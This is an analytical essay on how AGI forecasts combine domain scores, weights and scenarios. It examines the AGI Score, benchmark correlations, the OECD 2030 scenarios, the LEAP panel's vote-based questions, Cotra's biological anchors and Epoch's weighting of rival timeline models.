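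The coherence-based measure gives Gemini 3 Pro 67% on those 17 benchmarks. That score is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 tests memory that lasts from one session to the next. Omitting a domain in which a system is weak raises its score more under a rule that penalizes zeros than under a plain average.

Fourati also applies the stricter means within domains. GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to almost nothing, because the model gets all four points for recognising speech but none for distinguishing the sounds within words, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Fourati treats the original 60% as inflated, but it seems odd to conclude that a system that transcribes speech well can barely process sound because it can't keep a rhythm. Not letting strengths offset weaknesses makes more sense for memory, because many other tasks depend on it.

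All these means give 100% only when every domain is at 100%. A forecaster who requires a score of 100% for AGI therefore gets the same date whichever mean they use. The choice of mean affects how far from AGI today's systems appear, and also the forecast date if the threshold is below 100%.

### Ten points for hearing, ten for reasoning

Decision analysts hold that a weight in a sum has to reflect the value of moving from the worst to the best position on a particular scale. Many people instead set weights by how important each item is in general. Someone choosing a flat may consider rent extremely important, but if all the flats on the list cost within £10 of each other, rent should hardly affect the choice.

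The usual procedure is called swing weighting. The analyst asks people to imagine an option at the bottom of every scale and to choose the scale on which they would most like to move it to the top. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. People rate the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total so that the weights add to one.

Each scale in the AGI Score runs from zero points to the proficiency that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Equal weights therefore mean that going from no auditory ability to full marks counts as much as going from no reasoning ability to full marks. The points within domains imply similar trade-offs. Full marks for speech recognition count as much as full marks for deduction, planning and adaptation together, and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately counts as much as planning. Someone may agree with these comparisons, but choosing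 equal weights still means making them.

If the top of a scale changes, its weight should change too. If the mathematics scale ended at original research rather than calculus, the swing from bottom to top would be larger and should probably be worth more than ten points. Keeping it at ten would lower GPT-5's total, even though neither the model nor anyone's view of mathematics had changed.

Moderately different weights would not change GPT-5's total much. If an assessor valued the swings in reasoning and memory storage twice as highly as the other eight, the total would be 53%. If hearing and speed had half the weight of the rest, it would be 58%. Both totals are much closer to the published 57% than to Fourati's 24%, so for GPT-5 the decision to add the scores matters more than these choices of weight.

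Swing weighting also shows when scores should not be added. A weighted sum is valid only if each swing has the same value whatever the system can do in the other domains. If better reasoning is worth much more in a system that can remember last week's work, no fixed weight for reasoning is correct. An assessor would then have to judge combinations of abilities, or require a minimum memory score before counting points in other domains.

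### Ten per cent of the weight, none of the difference

The weights a person writes down, called nominal weights, can differ from the influence that components have on comparisons between systems. One way to measure a component's real influence is its share of the variance of the total, where variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. For a component with weight wᵢ and score sᵢ in a total S, the share is:

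wᵢ × Cov(sᵢ, S) ÷ Var(S)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a score has three equally weighted components, each with a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The variance of their sum is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8. Each correlated component contributes 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, or 39.6%, and the independent one contributes 1, or 20.8%. The correlated pair therefore has about 79% of the real influence, although its nominal weight is only two thirds. If the correlation were 1, the two components would rank every system identically, as if the list included one domain twice.

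A domain's real weight depends on which systems are compared. If only GPT-4 and GPT-5 are compared, a domain's share of the variance is its share of the 30-point difference between their scores. Reasoning accounts for 23% of that difference, mathematics and auditory processing for 20% each, and general knowledge for 3%. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed account for none of it, although together they hold 30% of the nominal weight.

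Adjusting the nominal weights cannot give every domain the same real influence here, because both models score zero on memory storage and no weight can make that domain affect the difference between them. The adjustment would also serve the wrong purpose, because variance shares explain why one model ranks above another, but the AGI Score also measures each model's distance from a fixed standard. Memory storage adds its full ten points to that distance for both models.

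### Why benchmarks agree with one another

Epoch AI measured how similarly 17 AI benchmarks rank models. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models tested on both and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. It included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark. The median correlation was 0.73.

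Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. The analysis further down the page reverses the two figures and refers to 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The summary's order is probably right, since it fits Epoch's statement that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

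Some of these correlations come from very few models. Two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The choice of models also matters, because Epoch relies on existing results and developers don't run every model on every test. Epoch warns that both problems affect the exact values.

Epoch sees the agreement as support for its capabilities index, which is meant to measure a single underlying factor. The index's correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but some agreement is inevitable because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. On a simple reading, most of the tests are redundant, and anyone who weights mathematics, coding and reasoning separately is counting one ability three times.

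But the correlations could also arise because different abilities improved over the same period. Epoch's results for METR's time horizon benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the later model higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Three laboratories each release one model a year for three years. Every year, the best model at coding is the worst at social tasks, and the worst at coding is the best at social tasks. But each new model beats all the models from earlier years at both. The correlation between the two abilities is −1 within any one year but 0.8 across all nine models, which is higher than Epoch's median. The two abilities are not redundant, because a buyer choosing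 among the newest models must give up some of one to get more of the other.

This makes it risky to treat benchmark correlations like the general factor in human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychological research that gives the term a technical meaning. Psychologists usually compare people with others of about the same age. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and running speed would also be correlated because both increase with age, but neither would be a measure of the other.

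Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove much of the common rise. Researchers could also compare models trained with similar amounts of computing power, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities correlated strongly with it. A more direct test would be to train a model further on coding alone and check whether its other abilities improved. A correlation that remained after these checks might still partly reflect shared training data or models built on one another. Reynolds warns that these can make apparently independent evidence dependent.

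The shared rise in scores is still a reason not to treat forecasts for mathematics, coding and reasoning as independent. But Epoch's correlations describe abilities that existing benchmarks measure and that have varied from model to model. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, while memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott consider the hardest domain to predict, stayed at zero.

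## Scenarios that bundle many domains: the OECD and the LEAP panel

A forecaster who expects some abilities to advance much faster than others can describe combinations of abilities, called scenarios, instead of adding up separate scores. Scenarios still involve weights, because someone has to decide which one the future most resembles, and that decision depends on how much each domain matters to that person.

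### Nine scores for each 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published it in February 2026 as a working paper, so it does not represent the OECD's official view. The paper scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of nine indicators the OECD developed to compare AI with people, where 5 is roughly human level. The table gives the scores for late 2024, for the scenario in which progress continues, and for two variants of that scenario.

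| Indicator | Late 2024 | Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
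| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If progress stalls, the scores stay where they were in late 2024. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on every indicator except the two for robotics, where it reaches 4.

Three of the eight variants hold one or more domains back. The other five push at least one domain ahead, as in a slow-progress 2030 with unusually good robots. In the forgetful variant, poor memory also lowers the scores for social interaction and problem solving, because both rely on remembering context. Hobbs and colleagues therefore built a dependence between domains into the scenario. They say language suffers too, but leave its score at 4.

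Both variants in the table total 30 points out of 45, so an equally weighted average would give them the same score, even though one AI cannot learn on the job and the other can barely handle objects. Publishing the whole profile shows this difference. A total would also count some abilities twice, since the language indicator includes reasoning and learning, and the robotic intelligence indicator includes interaction with people.

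The four main scenarios assume that the domains keep roughly their current relative speeds, so a single overall pace determines all nine scores. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate that pace with the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete more than half the time. In the stalled scenario, this length doubles once more and then stops growing. In the others it keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 30% longer if progress slows, the same time if it continues, and 10% less time if it accelerates.

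Small differences in pace compound quickly. Up to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the 57 months from October 2025 to mid-2030 allow about eight doublings, making the tasks about 280 times longer. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, there is time for fewer than five, and the tasks become about 26 times longer. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, there is time for sixteen, and the tasks become about 65,000 times longer.

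The four main scenarios assume that a single pace of progress drives every domain, which is a strong assumption about how the domains depend on one another. In these scenarios, if AI has reached level 4 in problem solving, it has also reached level 3 in robotics. The variants relax this assumption, but only for the few combinations that Hobbs and colleagues chose to describe.

They also interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hiroshi Ishiguro. They asked what AI would reliably achieve by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, and whether different abilities would improve in tandem. They did not ask for probabilities. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical and do not describe a rule for weighting one expert's opinion more than another's.

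The interviewees expected faster progress in language, structured reasoning and digital assistants than in robotics, creativity and open-ended social tasks. Their expectations for 2030 fit the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. Some also thought acceleration was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

### Four scenarios without odds

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great. The interviewees also had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress, so a precise figure could lead readers to think the interviewees knew more than they claimed.

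Assigning probabilities would also require a different set of scenarios, because probabilities add up to one only if the scenarios exclude each other and together cover every possibility. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios do not meet these conditions. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stall. Nine indicators with five levels each allow almost two million profiles.

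Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents its own five scenarios, which it stresses are not predictions, as a way to find policies that would work under a range of conditions. Officials don't need probabilities to choose a policy that works in every scenario. Publishing probabilities might even do harm if officials planned for the most likely scenario and neglected the rest.

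But many policies pay off in only one scenario. A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if progress accelerates, but is useless otherwise, is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. Somebody who knows only that acceleration is "plausible" cannot decide, because the word could mean 2% or 30%. In practice, officials will supply their own unexamined number, perhaps by treating the four scenarios as equally likely.

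The lack of probabilities also makes it harder to learn from events. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can complete four-hour software tasks about half the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes 80% of the time in May 2026. At a 50% success rate, it could almost certainly complete tasks longer than four hours. This is evidence against a general stall, though it fits a variant in which AI improves at coding and mathematics but at little else. If Hobbs and colleagues had published a probability for the stalled scenario in February, they could now show how much the new result changed it.

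A reasonable compromise would be to ask each interviewee for probabilities, including one for "none of these", and to publish all nine sets without averaging them. Readers could then see the probabilities and how much the interviewees disagree.

### What the 23% for rapid progress measures

The Forecasting Research Institute does attach numbers to scenarios. Since mid-2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel also includes superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Most questions are about single events. For example, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

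One question from the first round instead covers many domains at once. It describes three scenarios for what AI can do reliably and at reasonable cost at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult research problems. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between these two.

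The institute asked panellists to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote. To see how it relates to a probability, let p be a panellist's probability that rapid will really be the best match. Let a be the share of the panel that would vote for rapid in that case, and b the share that would vote for it otherwise. The panellist's expected vote is

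v = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Four panellists with very different beliefs can all expect a vote of 23%.

| What the panellist believes | p | a | b | Expected vote for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel will always judge correctly | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Some members will judge wrongly either way | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Half the panel would fail to recognise rapid progress | 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |
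| Rapid progress will not happen, but some will vote for it | 0% | any | 23% | 23% |

Only the panellist who trusts the panel completely gives an answer equal to their own probability. The others' probabilities range from 0% to 46%, and nobody can recover them from the 23% without knowing a and b.

The probability that rapid is the best match can be higher than the probability that AI achieves everything in the rapid scenario. Suppose a panellist gives each of the scenario's four achievements an even chance, treats them as independent, and would choose rapid if at least three occurred. The chance of at least three is 5 in 16, or 31%, but the chance of all four is 1 in 16, or 6%. Slow is also the best match if AI progresses less by 2030 than the slow scenario describes, so the 28% includes votes that panellists would cast if AI had stopped improving altogether.

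The institute at first presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. In November 2025 the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* challenged this, comparing the figure to an election forecast, in which an expected 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of winning. One of the researchers behind LEAP soon agreed to add that the scenarios were only "best matching", but defended calling the results probabilities. The researcher also explained that asking about a future vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. By 2 December the institute had changed its wording, and it now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

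The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't show how panellists understood the question when they answered. Some may have read the question as asking for their own probability of rapid progress, as the institute's first report did.

The critic objected mainly to the scenarios. Even the slow one requires considerable progress, and panellists who see it at the bottom of the scale may raise their expectations to match. Forecasters on Metaculus, for instance, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The LEAP researcher replied that "best matching" already covers slower progress, that more scenarios would make the survey more tiring, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

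The critic goes too far in calling the slow scenario AGI or nearly AGI, since its AI writes flawed novels and rarely has new scientific ideas. But the lack of an option for stagnation is a weakness, because a panellist who expects the OECD's stalled scenario has to give the same answer as one who expects kitchen robots. The institute says it is testing how framing affects the panel's answers, and those tests could include a version with that option.

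### One 2030, three verdicts

The survey's instructions state that progress may be slow in some domains and fast in others, and tell panellists to choose the scenario that "in sum" best represents their views. To choose, each panellist has to weight the domains by importance, but doesn't write the weights down.

Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer, as in the rapid scenario, but household robots still load dishwashers slowly and need occasional help, as in the slow one. Suppose also that the panel considers only these two domains and everybody agrees on the facts. The slow scenario is worth 0 points, moderate 1 and rapid 2, and each panellist chooses the scenario closest to their weighted score.

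| Panellist | Weight on coding | Weight on robotics | Weighted score | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Rapid |
| Emil | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Slow |
| Farah | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Moderate |

Dana might weight coding heavily because better software could speed up progress everywhere else, while Emil might be thinking of all the manual work people do. Neither has made a mistake about AI. Under this rule, panellists choose the rapid scenario if their weight on coding is above 0.75 and the slow one if it is below 0.25.

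Farah's verdict is the strangest because neither domain looks like the moderate scenario. Her strong and weak domains offset each other, as they do in the AGI Score. A panellist who instead counted the domains that fit each scenario would find one for rapid, one for slow and none for moderate. The verdict therefore depends on how the panellist matches domains to scenarios, as well as on the weights.

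If 23% of the panel weighted coding above 0.75 and 28% weighted it below 0.25, the vote would be 23% for rapid, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow. The average expert predicted this same split, but here it arises without any disagreement or uncertainty about the technology. To forecast the real vote, a panellist must predict both what AI will be able to do and which abilities the other panellists will care about in 2030.

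The OECD's profiles can describe this 2030 without weights, by scoring problem solving high and robotics low. But Hobbs and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they matched their interviewees' expectations to the main scenarios. An expert who expects excellent reasoning and clumsy robots doesn't exactly fit "slows" or "continues", so somebody had to decide which was closer.

The institute could make the weights visible by asking panellists to classify each domain separately before they choose an overall scenario. Comparing the two sets of answers would show which domains influenced the choice.

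### A majority vote on AGI

LEAP's eighth round, from April and May 2026, also relied on a future vote, but this time panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

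The 2050 date, which people may quote as the experts' date for AGI, leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches such a verdict this century. With that chance included, the probability of a verdict by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on a verdict this century reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens around 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

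The definition of AGI in this question gives panellists less room to apply their own weights than "best matching" does. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as human labour. Because every such occupation must qualify, the date depends on the hardest one, as in the surveys of AI researchers. Within an occupation, however, AI can fall short on up to 10% of these tasks, and panellists may disagree about whether to measure that share by number of tasks or by hours. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

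The LEAP panel excludes physical work, whereas in the AGI variant of the OECD's accelerated scenario, AI scores 5 on all nine indicators, including physical manipulation. A system that could do all office work but scored 4 in robotics might count as AGI for the LEAP panel but not for the OECD.

In the same round, the median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would take people 3.4 hours. The public's median was 3 hours. The Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out on 8 May, before the survey closed, and was already above the public's median and close to the experts'.

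### Ten points to distribute

Anyone can see the weights in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, which concerns how well prepared society would be if AGI arrived in 2030. The index does not predict when AGI will arrive. Its questions came from a November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants proposed questions about the world just before AGI that they would like an oracle to answer, then narrowed the list to eight.

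According to Hickman (2025), in *Announcing Indexes*, the participants chose the preliminary weights by each distributing ten points among the questions. The European Commission manual recommends a similar budget of points for short lists. The weights represent how informative the questions are relative to one another. Whoever creates an index also decides whether a "yes" to each question should raise or lower it. The index is the weighted average of the questions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

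A natural way to place a forecast on this scale is to convert a probability p of a good outcome into 200p − 100, so an even chance gives zero. Suppose an index has two questions, with weights of 3 and 1. On the first, forecasters give a 70% chance that a law will require safety audits, which converts to 40. On the second, they give a 40% chance that the world will avoid a serious AI accident, which converts to −20. The index is (3 × 40 − 20) ÷ 4 = 25. Like the weighted score of 0.73 for four domains, the index is not the probability of success.

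Evidence can still be counted twice when the weights are visible. For example, a second question about the same audits, with the same forecast and weight, would raise the index from 25 to 31. The workshop's participants wanted each question to add something new, so they discussed how far their questions were correlated. Metaculus also invites readers to say which weights they think are wrong, whereas LEAP's panellists cannot do this for the weights behind one another's votes.

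## Weights on rival models: the biological anchors and Epoch's review

A forecaster who has several theories of how AI will develop, and doesn't know which is right, needs credence weights. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used them in an influential 2020 forecast. She estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that its estimates were "very much in flux".

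Three years later, eight Epoch AI staff members weighted Cotra's model as a whole against four others, whereas Cotra had weighted the hypotheses within it.

### Six guesses from biology

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in nature. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and some process "trained" it. How much computation that took depends on what counts as training, and Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) lists them with her weights. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

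| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
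| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are much too low | Higher | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a program that predicts the next word of a text, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company, and each such lesson takes more computation. (In the table, one second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.) Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and the three anchors that differ only in their horizon together hold 65% of the weight.

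Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts when engineers first build them. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that a system trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already have been transformative. The evolution anchor's estimate is too high instead. She assumed about 10²¹ living ancestors at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, which makes the total enormous by the standards of machine learning. The genome anchor assumes a training process structured like evolution, and since AI systems don't look much like genomes, she raised its estimate and gave it 10%.

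The last row allows for the possibility that all six anchors' estimates are too low, but Cotra set aside no weight for the case where they are all too high.

With these weights, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### One growth forecast behind every anchor

To turn an amount of computation into a date, Cotra had to estimate when people would be able to afford it, and she based that estimate on three forecasts. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation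 needed for a given result every two to three and a half years.

If Rᵢ is the computation that anchor i requires, wᵢ is its weight, and C(t) is what a developer can afford in year t after allowing for better algorithms, the forecast is

P(t) = w₁ × P(R₁ ≤ C(t)) + … + w₆ × P(R₆ ≤ C(t))

The 10% for "none of these" adds little or nothing. C(t) appears in every term, so if it is too low, every term is too low, and no choice of weights can make the errors cancel. Spreading credence over the anchors protects the forecast against a mistake about one anchor, but not against a mistake that affects them all.

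C(t) differs slightly between anchors because Cotra allowed less room for algorithms to improve on anchors that already required little computation. But she derived all the rates from the same few studies, so if one was wrong, the others probably were too.

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's forecast with later data and finds that effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed. Her assumptions about prices and spending were close. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she had assumed would improve by about 30% a year but which about tripled each year.

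A simplified calculation shows how such an error affects the anchors. Suppose that effective computation starts at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate, and that each anchor's requirement equals its median.

| Anchor | Weight | Years from 2020 at 3.6× a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 10% | 18 | 10 |
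| Medium horizon | 30% | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10% | 32 | 17 |
| **Weighted average of the six** | | **21** | **11** |

Correcting the growth rate shortens every wait, and therefore the average, by 46%, which brings the average forward by ten years. Changing the weights has much less effect. Moving ten percentage points from the long horizon to the short one, which is a large change of opinion, brings the average forward by one year at the slower rate. Using the medium-horizon anchor alone would change the average by less than a year, because the high and low anchors offset each other. This fits Astral Codex Ten's observation that dropping all the other anchors barely affects the full model.

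Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers could target directly. At the later rate of threefold a year, the halving time is under eight months. Her adjustment was reasonable on its face, but it went in the wrong direction for all the anchors at once.

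The shared inputs can also move the date in the opposite direction. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors and weights and replaced the other inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
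| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Chance of affordable computation by 2050** | **46%** | **20%** |
| **Median date** | **2050** | **about 2090** |

The median moved by forty years without any change to the weights, and the spending forecasts were the largest cause. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters answered somewhat different questions. For example, they forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also did not accept her model as a whole. In a survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI (defined there as a year of economic growth above 15%) a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas her model with their inputs gives about 35%. By 2023, a training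 run had already cost more than their median forecast for 2024.

Cotra could have made the forecast more robust by weighting different values of the shared inputs as well as the anchors. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who considered the model overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simplified calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches only the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight, by 2035. Growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches every anchor except evolution, and these have 80% of the weight. A forecaster who gave the two rates even odds would have put the chance by 2035 at 42.5%. The difference is smaller with the real anchors, which cover wide ranges, but the forecast should still include uncertainty about growth as well as about brains.

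### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Part of the change was to the target, which had been a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI could then quickly improve itself until it could do the rest. She also considered short-horizon training more plausible, which in effect moved weight towards the anchors that require less compute, and she added a separate hypothesis for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

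She also corrected an input shared by every anchor, the 2020 price of computation, which she had set too high. Hadshar lists three reasons. The newest chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these made computation almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed. If prices halve every two and a half years, that is about eight years of decline. The lower price shortens the timeline under every anchor, but she had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

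The 2040 date therefore reflects new weights, new inputs and a less demanding definition of what Cotra was forecasting, so the shift from 2050 doesn't simply mean that she had become more optimistic about the technology.

### Eight colleagues and ten forecasts

For its 2023 review, Epoch AI collected ten forecasts and divided them into two groups. Five came from explicit models. Besides Cotra's, these were:

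- semi-informative priors, which treat AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and estimate the chance that the next ones succeed
- an insights-based model, which counts important discoveries and assumes that they continue at a steady pace
- whole brain emulation, which estimates when it will be possible to simulate an entire human brain
- phase transitions, which extrapolate from how often the world economy has shifted to a much more productive way of working

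The other five were judgements from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with a strong record), Cotra's personal update of 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes.

Eight staff members weighted the models and the judgements separately. They estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were "essentially accurate" (a credence weight), and how likely the forecaster or group behind each judgement was to be well calibrated on this subject (a trust weight). Epoch's appendix describes both more loosely as "relative trustworthiness". Epoch scaled each person's answers to add to one and then averaged them, which gave the eight staff members equal trust weights.

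| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |

| Judgement | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
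| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.08 |

Epoch combined the models with a linear pool. Each model starts from different assumptions, so the overall probability can be built up case by case:

P(TAI) = P(model 1) × P(TAI given model 1) + … + P(model 5) × P(TAI given model 5)

TAI stands for transformative AI, and P(model 1) is the probability that the assumptions of the first model hold. Epoch combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice in forecasting. Karnofsky and the Samotsvety team had considered the rival theories before giving their numbers, so there was no reason to treat one forecaster as right and the rest as wrong, and Epoch aimed to combine what they knew.

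### From 16% to 41% with the same five models

Epoch's combined figure for the models is 27% by 2050. Multiplying the printed chances by the average weights gives a slightly higher one:

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 29%

The difference arises because Epoch did not average the printed numbers. It fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast, as AI Impacts does for its survey, and averaged the fitted curves, which don't pass exactly through the printed points. For 2030 the effect is easier to see. The combined figure is 8%, equal to the highest of the five printed chances, although a weighted average of those chances would be about 6%. (The weights contain a small discrepancy too. The eight printed weights for the biological anchors average 0.52, and Epoch gives 0.50.)

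Cotra's model has half the weight but supplies 23.5 of the 29 points, so the total depends mainly on how much each person trusts it. With respondent 5's weights, the chance by 2050 is

0.14 × 47 + 0.43 × 11 + 0.29 × 8 + 0.07 × 8 + 0.07 × 25 = 16%

Respondent 3's weights give a probability of 41%, after a correction for rounded weights that add to 0.99. The other six people fall between 25% and 38%. All eight worked for the same organisation and weighted the same five models, so the range from roughly one in six to two in five comes from their weights alone. Respondent 5 put most of the weight on outside-view models, which rely on broad historical base rates, while respondent 3 trusted the inside view, which uses detailed evidence about how AI works.

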